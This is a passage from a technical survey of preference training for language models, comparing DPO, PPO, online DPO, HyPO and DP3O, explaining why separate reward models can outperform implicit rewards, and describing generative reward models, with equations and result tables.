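| Algorithm: DPO to PPO, best dataset only | 61.0 → 62.2 |
| Reward model: 13 to 70 billion parameters | 62.2 → 62.8 |
| Prompts: more mathematics and code | 62.8 → 62.4 |

PPO did better on all five datasets, and the average gain was statistically significant. It scored 2.9 points higher on coding, 2.3 higher on safety and 1.3 higher on reasoning, but 2.5 lower on truthfulness. The PPO policies were far more likely to work through a problem step by step, which may explain the gain in reasoning.

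But the choice of data made a much bigger difference. The best dataset was UltraFeedback, in which a language model had scored each answer separately for qualities such as helpfulness. Training on human votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots, lowered the safety score from 91.8 to 67.3 with DPO and to 79.4 with PPO.

A better reward model improved PPO less than expected. When Ivison and colleagues used the reward models to pick the best of 16 answers, the smaller one gave a gain of 5.8 points over the starting model and the larger one gave 10.3. After PPO training, the larger reward model led to an overall score only 0.6 points higher than the smaller one did. Most of that gain came from school mathematics, where accuracy rose from 53% to 58%. The larger reward model has 70 billion parameters, so using it to train a 13-billion-parameter policy also gives PPO a resource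 that DPO lacks.

A separate reward model can score answers to prompts for which nobody has compared answers. Training with a large reward model on prompts from the mathematics benchmark's own training set raised accuracy from the starting model's 46% to 62%. The smallest reward model did worse on prompts unlike those it had learned from. The broader mix of prompts in the table didn't help overall, and it lowered the average from 65.8 to 58.9 in a repeat of the experiment with Llama 3 8B. In that repeat, DPO scored 64.1 and PPO with an equally small reward model scored 64.9.

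Cost matters when the differences are this small. Lambert thinks DPO's greatest effect was to make experiments with preference training cheaper and easier, so that many more people could try them.

### Online DPO

Online DPO keeps the DPO loss but trains on fresh answers, which helps separate the effect of the samples from that of PPO. The method repeats three steps:

1. The current policy writes two answers to each prompt in a batch.
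2. A judge chooses the better answer in each pair.
3. The program updates the policy with the DPO loss on these pairs, then samples new ones.

Each update changes the probabilities of the two answers but doesn't account for how it will affect later samples. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* notes that the IPO and SLiC losses work in the same loop.

Online DPO needs no value network or clipping. Unlike the original DPO, though, it needs a separate judge, such as a reward model or an existing language model, unless the policy judges its own answers.

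Tang and colleagues measured the effect of fresh samples by comparing online and offline training with the IPO loss. They relabelled four public datasets using a preference model with 11 billion parameters in place of human annotators. They used these labels to train the offline policies and the model that judged the online policies' answers. The policies and the judge had 770 million parameters each. Online training reached a higher peak on all four datasets, with the largest leads on summaries and helpful dialogue. They tried many settings for offline training but only one for online training, so better tuning can't explain online training's lead.

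They then tested several explanations. First, they recorded every pair from an online run and trained a new policy on the recording. Training in the original order reproduces the online run. Training on the same labelled pairs in random order was little better than training on the original dataset on three of the four tasks, but slight shuffling did no harm. A pair therefore seems most useful when the policy is likely to write similar answers. *Large Language Model Post-Training*, a survey by Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), accordingly classes answers replayed from earlier versions of a policy as off-policy.

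Training a new offline policy on pairs written by a fully trained online policy helped very little, even though the answers were good. Datasets worked better when at least one answer in each pair came from the starting policy. Using larger policies, with up to 11 billion parameters, narrowed the gap between offline and online training only slowly.

Fresh samples can also help next-token training. When Tang and colleagues fine-tuned on the preferred response in each pair, online training did better than offline training on two of three datasets and about the same on the third, which was made up of Chatbot Arena conversations. Training on a shuffled recording of the online samples nearly matched online training, so the order of the samples mattered less with this loss than with IPO.

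### When fresh samples matter

Tajwar and colleagues found that the value of fresh samples depends on how far the policy has to move. In one task, the reward favoured the shortest possible answers, which the starting policy rarely produced. Fresh samples and losses that lower the probability of rejected answers both helped, and online DPO did best, ahead of PPO. In another task, the reward favoured answers of about 203 tokens, the average length in the data, and all the methods performed similarly.

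Training could also reuse samples to some extent. PPO did about as well with eight updates on each batch as with one, probably because clipping limits the effect of old samples. Fine-tuning on the best answers improved with a second update on each batch, but many more could make the results worse.

Tajwar and colleagues warn that online DPO won't always beat PPO, and it didn't in Xu and colleagues' dialogue tests. But both studies found that other methods can achieve much of PPO's advantage over ordinary DPO.

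Next-token prediction can replace the DPO loss in this loop too. In *Direct Advantage Regression*, He, Zhao and colleagues (2025) had a language model score the policy's fresh answers, then trained the policy with a next-token loss weighted according to those scores. The method beat online RLHF and online training on a language model's choices, both in comparisons judged by GPT-4 Turbo and on MT-Bench. Some of the gain may come from better labels, since the labeling model's scores agreed with people more often than its choices did.

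### Fresh samples or a separate judge?

Tang and colleagues gave their online policies a separate preference model as well as fresh samples. In *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (September 2026), Zhang, Zhou and Cai argued that the preference model accounts for a substantial part of the gap between offline and iterative methods. They compared DPO with three rounds of iterative DPO on HH-RLHF, using policies of 1.4 and 2.8 billion parameters and a larger reward model in place of people. The iterative method's preference model started from the same checkpoint as the policy and learned from the same comparisons.

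Iterative DPO performed better at both sizes. The separate preference model was also more accurate on newly generated answers than DPO's implicit reward, and its estimated preference probabilities were closer to the true ones. Tang and colleagues also found their preference models more accurate than policies of the same size, but those models could process both answers together, whereas Zhang and colleagues' model scored each answer separately.

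Their method, DP3O, keeps the separate judge but doesn't use fresh samples. It trains a preference model on the original comparisons, then uses its estimates as targets for the policy. This is a form of distillation. Let $m$ be the usual DPO margin and $\hat p$ the preference model's probability for the recorded choice. A loss that mixes $\hat p$ with the original label has the form

$$L = -q\log\sigma(m)-(1-q)\log\sigma(-m),\qquad q=(1-\alpha)+\alpha\hat p$$

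With $\alpha=0$, this is ordinary DPO. If $\alpha=1$, the preference model gives the chosen answer a 70% chance of winning, and the policy currently gives it 62% (a margin of 0.5), then the update is about a fifth as strong as in DPO. Training stops widening the margin at 0.85, whereas DPO would keep widening it as if every annotator agreed.

Zhang and colleagues reported that DP3O beat leading offline methods and performed about as well as iterative DPO, with about 42% less training time. This suggests that a separate judge can help even when the policy never trains on its own samples.

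Tang and colleagues' shuffled recording is a counterexample, because the policy trained on it fell short of online training even though a separate preference model had labelled every pair. The recording included only the winner and loser of each pair, not the model's confidence, and the two studies used different losses and data. DP3O may have done better because of its extra information, but neither experiment tests this.

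### Ranking well and writing well

DPO trains a policy to favour chosen answers over rejected ones. In *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) measured how often a trained policy gives the chosen answer the higher probability, which they called ranking accuracy. A range of open models scored below 60% on most common datasets.

They also calculated what perfect training could achieve. If a share $s$ of annotators prefers the chosen answer, the ideal policy for both DPO and RLHF satisfies

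$$\frac{\pi^*(y_w\mid x)}{\pi^*(y_l\mid x)}=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\left(\frac{s}{1-s}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

Suppose three in four annotators prefer an answer that is 1,000 times less probable than the other under the reference model. At $\beta=0.1$, the last factor is $3^{10}$, about 59,000, so the ideal policy reverses the order. At $\beta=0.2$, the factor is only $3^5 = 243$, so the answer most annotators rejected would still be more probable after perfect training.

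The table gives results on AlpacaFarm, a set of comparisons with several annotators per pair. The ideal figures are medians over a range of $\beta$ values.

| Model | Accuracy, whole answer | Ideal | Accuracy, average per token | Ideal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B DPO | 42% | 99% | 54% | 98% |
| Tülu 2 DPO 7B | 42% | 99% | 53% | 97% |
| Gemma 7B IT | 40% | 93% | 54% | 73% |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 40% | 99% | 53% | 97% |

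The whole-answer figures are below chance partly because people often prefer longer answers, which tend to have lower probabilities. The ideal also assumes perfect training on these comparisons, whereas Zephyr and Tülu were trained on UltraFeedback. So the gap is partly due to preferences carrying over poorly from one dataset to another. Llama 2 Chat, which Meta trained with PPO, had the same problem as the DPO models.

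Chen and colleagues trace much of the failure to the DPO loss, which rarely reversed a wrong ranking in the reference model. If the reference model makes the rejected answer $e^{30}$ times as probable as the chosen one, training at $\beta=0.1$ can reach a margin of 2 while the rejected answer is still $e^{10}$ times as probable. The loss is then only 0.13, so widening the margin further would reduce it very little. The implicit reward ranks this pair correctly because it measures the change from the reference model, but the policy still ranks it wrongly.

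A policy with low ranking accuracy can still generate good answers, because ranking accuracy is measured on pairs of existing answers, while win rate is measured on the answers the policy generates. The policy can improve by generating a third answer that is better than both existing ones. Chen and colleagues found that ranking accuracy and win rate rose together while the policy was close to the reference model, but moved in opposite directions once the policy was too far from it.

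Tang and colleagues found a similar split between classification accuracy and answer quality when they used the implicit reward. Their offline policies classified 60% to 70% of the original pairs correctly, while the online policies stayed slightly below 50% but wrote better answers. Online training keeps switching to new answers, so it doesn't train the policy to rank a fixed set well.

### Over-optimisation without a reward model

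Direct methods can be overoptimized even though they have no separate reward model to exploit. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* tested DPO, IPO and SLiC on Reddit summaries, using policies of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters and seven values of $\beta$. GPT-4 compared the policies' summaries with those in the dataset.

As the policies moved further from the reference model, their win rates rose and then fell. With a weak KL constraint, quality often peaked only a quarter of the way through the first pass over the data. The smallest policy deteriorated almost immediately. IPO was less prone to this decline than DPO and SLiC, and at 6.9 billion parameters it showed little or no over-optimisation.

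Gao and colleagues' curves for PPO and best-of-N fitted these results about equally well when the win rate replaced the gold score. The similar curves don't prove a common cause, since a direct method never uses a reward model to score unfamiliar answers during training.

Answer length contributed to over-optimisation. The implicit reward followed answer length more closely in smaller policies. But penalising length didn't prevent over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

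For policies of the same size, neither the training loss nor the implicit reward's accuracy on the comparisons reliably predicted the win rate. To decide when to stop training, a developer using DPO therefore still needs a person or another model to judge newly written answers.

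## Explanations of why a separate reward model can help (from 2024)

Policies trained with a separate reward model usually write better answers than policies trained with DPO, even when both methods start from the same comparisons. The reward model can't contain extra information about people, because of the data processing inequality. Swamy and colleagues checked that the advantage was real by removing as many other differences as they could. They used human comparisons of Reddit summaries and Pythia, a family of small open models. The reward model and the DPO policy started from the same fine-tuned checkpoint and learned from the same data, and the reward model had just one extra layer. Both arms used the DPO loss. For online DPO, each pair consisted of the summaries that the reward model ranked first and last among 25 from the policy.

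GPT-4o then compared the trained policies' summaries with human-written ones. Swamy and colleagues reported these win rates:

| Training | 1.4 billion parameters | 2.8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 26.2% | 30.5% |
| DPO on the human comparisons | 49.7% | 54.9% |
| The same, with a second pass | 52.2% | – |
| Online DPO, starting from the fine-tuned model | 56.1% | 60.8% |
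| Online DPO, starting from the DPO policy | 59.3% | 59.4% |

The policy in the last row had already learned from every comparison, yet a reward model trained on the same comparisons improved it further. Most explanations of the puzzle start from the fact that the inequality limits how much information the data contains, but not how well a particular network can extract that information from a finite dataset.

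### When both routes lead to the same policy

Swamy and colleagues first worked out when a reward model should make no difference. Their basic theorem has three conditions:

- Training finds the exact optimum of each loss.
- There is no reference model. The second stage instead maximises the reward plus the policy's entropy, a measure of how varied its answers are.
- The reward model can represent exactly the same scores as the policy can through its log-probabilities.

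In the proof, the third condition implies that the reward model that best fits the comparisons has the form $\hat r = \log \hat\pi$ for some policy $\hat\pi$. The second stage finds the policy closest to $e^{\hat r}/Z$. Since $e^{\hat r} = \hat\pi$, reinforcement learning returns the policy that a direct fit would have found. This holds for any number of comparisons, however well they cover the possible answers. RLHF and DPO with a reference model are equivalent in the same way if the network can also represent the policies that would be best with no limits on the network.

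Real training breaks all of these conditions to some degree. The explanations differ over which violation matters.

### Judging may be simpler than writing

Swamy and colleagues propose that the function needed to judge outputs is often simpler to learn than the one needed to produce good outputs. Judging a route through a maze only requires checking that it crosses no walls and ends at the exit, while producing one requires knowing the right turn at every junction. If neural networks learn simple functions from fewer examples than complicated ones, a reward model can find a simple rule that fits the comparisons. Reinforcement learning then has to consider only the policies that are best under some simple rule, while DPO searches among all policies. On this account, the reward model adds the assumption that preferences follow a simple rule, but no information beyond the comparisons.

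The assumption about neural networks is essential because the reward model and the policy in the experiment above were nearly the same network. There were as many possible reward models as possible policies, so the number of candidates alone would give neither an advantage.

DPO also fits a reward, so one might expect it to find the same simple rule. But it has to express the rule through next-token probabilities. Suppose an answer has two words and people care only whether the second is polite, which earns a reward of 1. After first word A, the reference model writes a polite second word 90% of the time. After first word B, it does so 10% of the time. A reward model only has to recognise polite words. The best policy must also favour A over B. For each beginning of an answer, $y_{\le t}$, its adjustment to the reference model depends on

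$$q(y_{\le t}) = \beta \log \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x,\,y_{\le t})}\big[e^{r(x,y)/\beta}\big]$$

At $\beta = 1$, this comes to 0.93 for A and 0.16 for B. DPO therefore has to learn a difference of 0.77 between two first words that people don't care about, and the difference depends on what the reference model is likely to write next. As Swamy and colleagues put it, learning these values amounts to learning the policy itself. A simple formula turns the values into a policy, but computing the values from a reward requires solving a reinforcement learning problem.

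They considered several other explanations for the gap in their experiment. More training samples didn't seem to be the reason, since nearly tripling the number of prompts for online DPO barely improved its win rate. Unusually varied comparisons weren't necessary for a reward model either, since online training still improved the DPO policy when all the comparisons were between the fine-tuned model's own summaries, with GPT-4o as the annotator.

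Their evidence that summaries are easy to judge is that a reward model with 1.4 billion parameters picked the best of up to 25 summaries from a 6.9-billion-parameter policy almost as well as one with 6.9 billion. The reward model's size may matter more for other tasks, since Ivison and colleagues' larger reward model gave nearly twice the best-of-N gain of their smaller one on a broader set of benchmarks.

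The most direct tests were designed to remove the difference in difficulty. In the first, the policy wrote two-word summaries, less than a tenth of the usual maximum length, so there was very little to plan. GPT-4o wrote and ranked the training pairs. Online DPO raised the DPO policy's win rate only from 21.9% to 23.2%, compared with a gain of almost 10 points for ordinary summaries.

In the second, the reward was ROUGE-L, which measures how many of a summary's words appear in the same order in a human-written reference summary. The models never saw this reference. A perfect judge would have to know the reference, and anyone who knew it could copy it, so judging should be about as hard as writing. DPO scored 0.354, and a further round of online DPO scored 0.352. A second pass of ordinary DPO scored 0.358, so there was room to improve.

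Both results match the prediction, but the second is ambiguous. A reward model that can't see the reference summary may be a poor judge, and training against one wouldn't help under any explanation. Varying the amount of data was also inconclusive. The theory implies that the advantage of online training disappears with unlimited comparisons, but it stayed at about 10 to 12 points when Swamy and colleagues trained on smaller and larger fractions of the dataset. They infer that even the full dataset is much too small to determine the best policy for summaries.

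### Rewards that depend on wording

Swamy and colleagues also found that a separate reward model predicted people's choices in held-out comparisons better than an implicit reward did. Removing the reference model from the implicit reward narrowed this gap but didn't close it. In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) offer a different explanation, arguing that implicit rewards depend too much on the particular words in an answer.

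They first dispute the idea that an implicit reward is less accurate because the policy has to learn to write good answers as well as judge them. Suppose a task has correct and incorrect answers, and an accurate judge must score every correct answer at least $\delta$ higher than every incorrect one. They prove that an implicit reward can do this even if

$$\pi(\text{correct}\mid x) \le e^{\delta/\beta}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{correct}\mid x)$$

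With $\delta = 0.2$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the factor is 7.4. If the reference model produces a correct answer once in a billion attempts, a policy that produces one seven times in a billion can still distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones perfectly.

Razin and colleagues tested this on Hamiltonian cycles, routes that visit every point in a network once and return to the start. Such a route is easy to check, but no known method finds one quickly in every network. They trained a Pythia model with 1 billion parameters on pairs of valid and invalid routes. The implicit reward identified the valid route in 99.3% of new pairs, but the policy behind it never wrote a valid route. A separate reward model identified the valid route in 98.0% of new pairs.

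This shows that judging well doesn't require writing well, but it doesn't fully refute Swamy and colleagues. The theorem shows that an accurate implicit reward exists, but not how many comparisons a network needs to find it. Hamiltonian cycles may also be an easy case. If correct answers are extremely rare after every possible beginning, $q$ is close to zero until the last few tokens, so the policy has almost nothing to plan. Good summaries are much more common, so their early words matter more.

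Razin and colleagues' explanation can be illustrated with one-word answers. Suppose the training comparisons prefer "Yes" to "No", and the test is whether the model prefers "Sure" to "Never". If training changes only the output layer's list of numbers for each token, DPO adjusts the lists for "Yes" and "No" but not those for "Sure" and "Never". The implicit rewards for "Sure" and "Never" therefore stay equal, and accuracy on that pair stays at chance, 50%.

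A separate reward model instead has one list of numbers that it applies to every answer. Let $h$ be the network's internal state after it reads the prompt and an answer. One training step on a chosen answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$ changes the score of any new answer $y$ by

$$\Delta r(y) = c\,\langle h(y),\ h(y_w) - h(y_l)\rangle, \qquad c > 0$$

If "Sure" is closer to "Yes" in the network's internal states and "Never" is closer to "No", training the model to rank "Yes" and "No" also teaches it to rank "Sure" and "Never". This requires pretraining to have given similar states to words with similar meanings.

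The implicit reward can do worse when answers are longer. If two words are both likely in the same place, raising the probability of one tends to lower that of the other. Training can therefore lower the reward of an answer that means the same as the preferred one but uses different words.

In a simple test, each prompt asked whether the model agreed with a statement. Razin and colleagues wrote four answers that agreed and four that disagreed, and trained models to prefer agreement. Separate reward models and implicit rewards both ranked the original answers perfectly. On paraphrases of those answers, the separate reward models were still 100% accurate, but the implicit rewards were right only about 2% of the time, because they had learned to prefer disagreement.

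The researchers then trained six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on two realistic datasets: UltraFeedback, which covers general chat, and RewardMATH, which contains mathematics solutions. The table gives the average accuracy.

| Training data | Test answers | Separate reward model | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | Same kind as in training | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| UltraFeedback | Paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
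| UltraFeedback | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| RewardMATH | Same kind as in training | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| RewardMATH | Mathematics from another dataset | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| RewardMATH | General chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

In the fifth row, the implicit rewards were almost perfect on one set of mathematics solutions and close to chance on another. But separate reward models did not always generalise better. In the third row, after training on chat, implicit rewards were about 10 points more accurate on mathematics and code. Razin and colleagues don't explain this advantage, and they expect factors other than wording to play a part too.

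They tested two smaller differences, and neither explained the gap. Separate reward models normally score only the final internal state, while an implicit reward adds up terms from every token, so they trained a separate reward model on all the intermediate states. An implicit reward also includes a reference model, so they tried removing it.

Separate reward models also put more distance between the scores of good and bad answers, relative to the overall spread of scores. Earlier theory suggests that this makes reinforcement learning easier, because a policy learns slowly when all its answers get similar rewards. But the greater distance can't explain the gap in the summarisation experiment, because online DPO used only the order of the answers, not their scores.

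### Data that covers what the policy might write

Accuracy on existing answers isn't enough if the policy starts writing something else. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, studied how widely the comparisons must cover the possible answers. In their analysis, the reference model writes the answers that people compare. It covers a policy $\pi$ well if

$$\max_{x,y}\ \frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} \le C$$

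for some reasonably small number $C$. Song and colleagues prove that DPO is safe only if this holds for every possible policy, which means that the reference model must give every possible answer a probability of at least $1/C$. RLHF needs it only for policies within a certain KL divergence of the reference model.

A case with three answers shows how DPO can fail. Suppose the reference model gives each of the first two answers half the time and almost never gives the third, and people like the first two equally. At $\beta = 1$, DPO could lower the implicit reward of both by 0.1 without changing the loss, because the gap between them would still be zero. But their probabilities would fall to 45% each, leaving almost 10% for the third answer, which no one has judged. If the reference model gives the third answer a probability of $e^{-50}$, the policy's KL divergence from the reference model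 would be about 4.4 nats. If that probability is exactly zero, the divergence would be infinite.

RLHF would notice the third answer, because it charges the KL penalty on the policy's own samples. If the reward model's scores always lie between $-R$ and $R$, then

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{RLHF}}\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) \le \frac{2R}{\beta}$$

because moving away from the reference model can never gain more than $2R$ in reward. The guarantee depends on that limit. A reward model that gave the third answer an unlimited score would also fail, but developers commonly clip or rescale the scores. The guarantee can also be weak, since a policy can stay within the KL limit and still make some answers vastly more probable.

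Moving probability towards unseen answers is sometimes good. Song and colleagues give an example with three answers in which the second lies halfway between the other two in the features that determine the policy's probabilities. If the comparisons cover only the first two and people prefer the second, DPO can correctly extrapolate that the third is better still. The third answer then gains probability from both answers in the data, including the preferred one.

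To test their theory, Song and colleagues added the missing penalty to DPO without adding a judge. Their method, HyPO, uses the loss

$$L_{\text{HyPO}} = L_{\text{DPO}} + \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

HyPO computes the first term from the recorded comparisons and estimates the second from new, unlabelled answers. On Reddit summaries, a 1.4-billion-parameter policy's win rate rose from 42.2% with DPO to 46.4% with HyPO, while its KL divergence fell from 44.9 to 27.1. With 2.8 billion parameters, the win rate rose from 44.4% to 50.5%. An 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model trained on UltraFeedback also did better with HyPO than with DPO on two chat benchmarks, though on one it only matched the model before training.

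Fresh samples can therefore provide some of RLHF's advantage over DPO without a reward model. HyPO still won less often than PPO in comparable published experiments. Swamy and colleagues, who include some of the same researchers, add that a gap remained between their own online and offline arms even though both used the same form of regularisation. This argument is weaker than it looks because the online arm trained on summaries from the policy, which covered the policy's likely outputs much better than the old comparisons did.

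### When one of the models is too limited

The equivalence theorem also assumes that the networks are flexible enough. Shi, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, drop this assumption but still assume unlimited comparisons and perfect training. They find that RLHF does at least as well as DPO if only the policy is too limited, and that DPO does at least as well as RLHF if only the reward model is too limited.

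The example has three possible answers. A and B are equally good, with a reward of 1, and C has a reward of 0. The reference model writes each a third of the time. The limited network must score C exactly halfway between A and B.

If only the policy has this limit, a flexible reward model learns the true rewards. Reinforcement learning then trains the policy to avoid C by almost always writing A. DPO can't find this solution, because raising A above C would push B below C, and B also beats C in the comparisons. It fits the comparisons best by scoring all three answers equally, which leaves the policy unchanged.

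If only the reward model has the limit, it makes the same compromise and gives all three answers the same score, so RLHF leaves the policy unchanged. DPO can now learn the comparisons perfectly and writes A and B half the time each. The table shows the average reward minus the KL penalty at $\beta = 0.1$.

| What is limited | RLHF | DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| The policy | 0.89 | 0.67 |
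| The reward model | 0.67 | 0.96 |
| Both, in the same way | 0.67 | 0.67 |

Shi and colleagues prove that online DPO, which trains on fresh samples, can still do worse than RLHF when only the policy is limited, even with a sampling scheme designed to bring the two methods closer. When the policy and reward model have the same limit, online DPO beats both RLHF and ordinary DPO in some cases.

They tested these predictions with a 774-million-parameter GPT-2 and an existing safety classifier that stood in for people's true preferences. To limit the policy, they froze the first half of its layers. RLHF, which could use the true reward, then outperformed online DPO. When they instead froze most of the reward model, DPO performed better.

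Shi and colleagues think this pattern can explain earlier results, such as PPO's success on programming problems, where automatic tests provide a perfect reward. They attribute DPO's early win over PPO on film reviews to a weak reward model, but DPO also beat PPO there when PPO used the true reward.

Their second result concerns limited data and supports the idea that judging is simpler. Suppose answers have $d$ features but people care about only $k$ of them, in which case the reward is called sparse. A reward model can take advantage of this. The policy's target is no longer sparse, because it also includes what the reference model is likely to write next, as in the example of the polite second word. For answers of two tokens and $n$ comparisons, Shi and colleagues construct a case in which the squared errors in the learned rewards scale as

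$$\text{reward model: } \frac{k\log d}{n}, \qquad \text{DPO: } \frac{d}{n}$$

If only 5 of 1,000 features matter, $k \log d$ is about 35, so the reward model's error would be roughly a thirtieth of DPO's, ignoring constant factors.

The reward model's advantage in this comparison might not hold in real training. Achieving the smaller error requires limiting the number of features the reward model can use, and finding the best set within that limit can take an impractical amount of computation. For a faster method, Shi and colleagues guarantee only an error of about $\sqrt{k\log d/n}$. Their lower limit on DPO's error applies when $n$ is at least about $d^2$, and in that range the faster method's guarantee is no better than DPO's. They also ran a more practical experiment with 1,000 to 9,000 comparisons of safety or general quality, in which a separate reward model learned preferences better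 than DPO's implicit reward when data was scarce.

### Where the explanations conflict

Swamy and colleagues attribute the lower accuracy of implicit rewards to the difficulty of learning to write, while Razin and colleagues attribute it to dependence on wording. Testing on single-token answers would help distinguish these explanations. Such answers have no later text to plan for, so if Swamy and colleagues are right, a separate reward model should have no advantage. If Razin and colleagues are right, it should have an advantage whenever the test answers use words that were absent from training.

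The existing experiments don't settle this. The test with two-word summaries measured how good the policy's new summaries were, not how well each kind of reward scored unfamiliar words. The ROUGE-L result fits both explanations, because ROUGE-L counts only exact wording and not paraphrases, so an implicit reward's dependence on wording doesn't put it at a disadvantage.

A better experiment would vary the length of the answers and the familiarity of their wording separately. The two explanations predict an advantage for the separate reward model in different cases:

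| Answers | Familiar wording | New wording |
|---|---|---|
| One token | Neither explanation | Wording only |
| Long, with much to plan | Difficulty of writing only | Both explanations |

The experiment should also train a policy with each kind of reward. Razin and colleagues accept that the difficulty of generating responses may explain why RLHF policies produce better responses than DPO policies, even if it doesn't explain why RLHF's reward models rank responses more accurately.

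Testing the role of coverage would require three policies with the same starting point and supply of fresh answers. The first would use the answers only to compute a KL penalty, as in HyPO. The second would train on them with labels from DPO's implicit reward, and the third with labels from a separate reward model. If poor coverage causes most of the gap, the first policy should do about as well as the third. If the source of the labels matters more, the third should clearly beat the other two.

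Two results suggest that it matters which model judges the outputs. Swamy and colleagues found that a DPO policy could improve its win rate by using its implicit reward to choose among its own summaries, but that a separate reward model chose better ones. Zhang and colleagues improved DPO by using a separate preference model's probabilities, without generating new samples.

Training on much larger sets of comparisons would show how much the networks' limits matter. If the gap comes from scarce data, unfamiliar wording or poor coverage, it should shrink as the comparisons include more kinds of answers, but it should remain if the policy cannot represent the best solution. The steady gap of 10 to 12 points on summaries fits either a limited policy or a dataset that is still far too small.

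## Reward models that write their verdicts (from 2024)

A standard reward model outputs a single number and can't write text. A generative reward model keeps the language model's original output layer, so it can write its verdict. Learning from comparisons then becomes next-token prediction, as critics of RLHF had wanted, but usually only for the reward model. Most developers still train the policy against the verdicts with reinforcement learning or online DPO.

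### Reading a verdict

The judge's prompt contains a user's request, two answers labelled "A" and "B", and an instruction to name the better one. If the Rayleigh answer about the sky is A, the correct continuation is "A", and the training loss is

$$L(\phi) = -\log \pi_\phi(\text{“A”}\mid x, y_A, y_B)$$

where $\phi$ stands for the judge's parameters. The loss counts only the verdict, so the judge doesn't learn to write either answer. With Branwen's ranked list, by contrast, the policy has to predict the answers as well as their order. In both methods the verdict depends on the two answers together, so a model can reproduce circular preferences.

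Judges often favour an answer because of its position in the prompt. Developers can correct for this by asking twice, with the order reversed, and averaging:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) = \tfrac12\big[\pi_\phi(\text{“A”}\mid x, y_1, y_2) + \pi_\phi(\text{“B”}\mid x, y_2, y_1)\big]$$

If the judge gives $y_1$ a probability of 80% when it comes first and 50% when it comes second, the average is 65%. A judge that always gave 80% to the first answer would average 50%, which correctly shows no preference.

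The judge can also write out its reasoning before giving a verdict. The verdict then depends on the reasoning it happened to write, so developers often sample several attempts and combine the verdicts.

### From AI-written comparisons to trained judges

Anthropic's Constitutional AI (2022) used a language model's judgements as training data. According to *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024), a language model gave feedback on answers and refined them, and the developers used this data to train a separate reward model. They then froze the reward model and used it for reinforcement learning. They called this reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). A 2023 comparison the paper cites found RLAIF and RLHF about equally effective. Its researchers also tried having the language model judge answers directly during PPO, but found that this took a lot of computation.

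Yuan and colleagues removed the separate reward model and had the policy judge its own answers. They fine-tuned Llama 2 70B on 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 examples of judging. A fine-tuned model had written the judgements in these examples, and the researchers kept only those that agreed with human rankings. Each round of training then had four steps:

1. A fixed model, Llama 2-Chat 70B, wrote new prompts.
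2. The policy wrote four answers to each prompt.
3. The policy gave each answer a short written assessment and a score out of 5. It did this three times, and the program averaged the scores.
4. DPO trained the policy on the best and worst answers to each prompt.

| Stage of training | Agreement with human rankings of pairs | Win rate against GPT-4 Turbo | Relative answer length |
|---|---|---|---|
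| Human-written answers only | 65.1% | – | – |
| Judging examples added | 78.7% | 9.9% | 1.0 |
| After one round on its own verdicts | 80.4% | 15.4% | 1.4 |
| After two rounds | 81.7% | 20.4% | 2.3 |

The policy became a better judge even though the later rounds included no new examples of judging. But most of the improvement, 13.6 of 16.6 points, came from the examples that the researchers had checked against human rankings. The win rates are also harder to interpret because the answers grew longer, and judges such as GPT-4, which chose the winners, tend to favour longer answers. The researchers' own blind comparisons on 50 prompts showed the same trend as GPT-4's choices. Gains were smaller in mathematics and reasoning, so the researchers suggested that the method mainly helps a model use knowledge it already has.

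The judging instructions strongly affected accuracy. The model trained only on human-written answers agreed with people on 65.1% of pairs when told to award a point for each of five qualities, but on 26.6% when told to pick one of five descriptions of overall quality.

*Generative Verifiers* (Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues, 2024) trained separate judges for problems with correct answers. The judge reads one solution and the question "Is the answer correct (Yes/No)?", and its score is the probability of "Yes". A second version checks the solution step by step before answering, and its score is the average probability of "Yes" over 32 such checks.

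In one problem, Hulu and Disney Plus cost $10 a month each, with 20% off for buying both. The proposed solution used $10 as the price of both services together, so its answer was $8 instead of $16. A standard reward model scored this solution 0.999, while the judge that reasoned found the mistake and scored it 0.0015.

Using the judges for best-of-N selection among answers from Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro raised accuracy on school mathematics from 73% to 93.4%. The advantage over a standard reward model was smaller. On college mathematics, the generative judge reached 56.1% and the standard one 53.0%. Without written reasoning, generative judges did about as well as standard ones or slightly better, so most of their advantage came from the reasoning rather than the next-token loss. Both versions of the generative judge beat judges trained with DPO.

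To get examples of reasoning, Zhang and colleagues had Gemini 1.0 Pro check solutions against a correct one, then kept the checks that reached the right verdict. Filtering by verdict alone works poorly because a guess is right half the time. The trained judges, with up to 9 billion parameters, did better than Gemini 1.0 Pro did with prompting alone.

Mahan and colleagues published *Generative Reward Models* in October 2024. Rafael Rafailov, one of DPO's inventors, and Nathan Lile helped write it and later studied together how well such judges train policies. DeepSeek-GRM followed in 2025. *ConsistRM* (Liang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a judge trained with reinforcement learning to write its own evaluation rules and detailed critiques before it scores an answer. The 27-billion-parameter version picked the better answer in 88.5% of pairs on RewardBench, a standard test of reward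 models, and in 67.2% of pairs from Chatbot Arena users.

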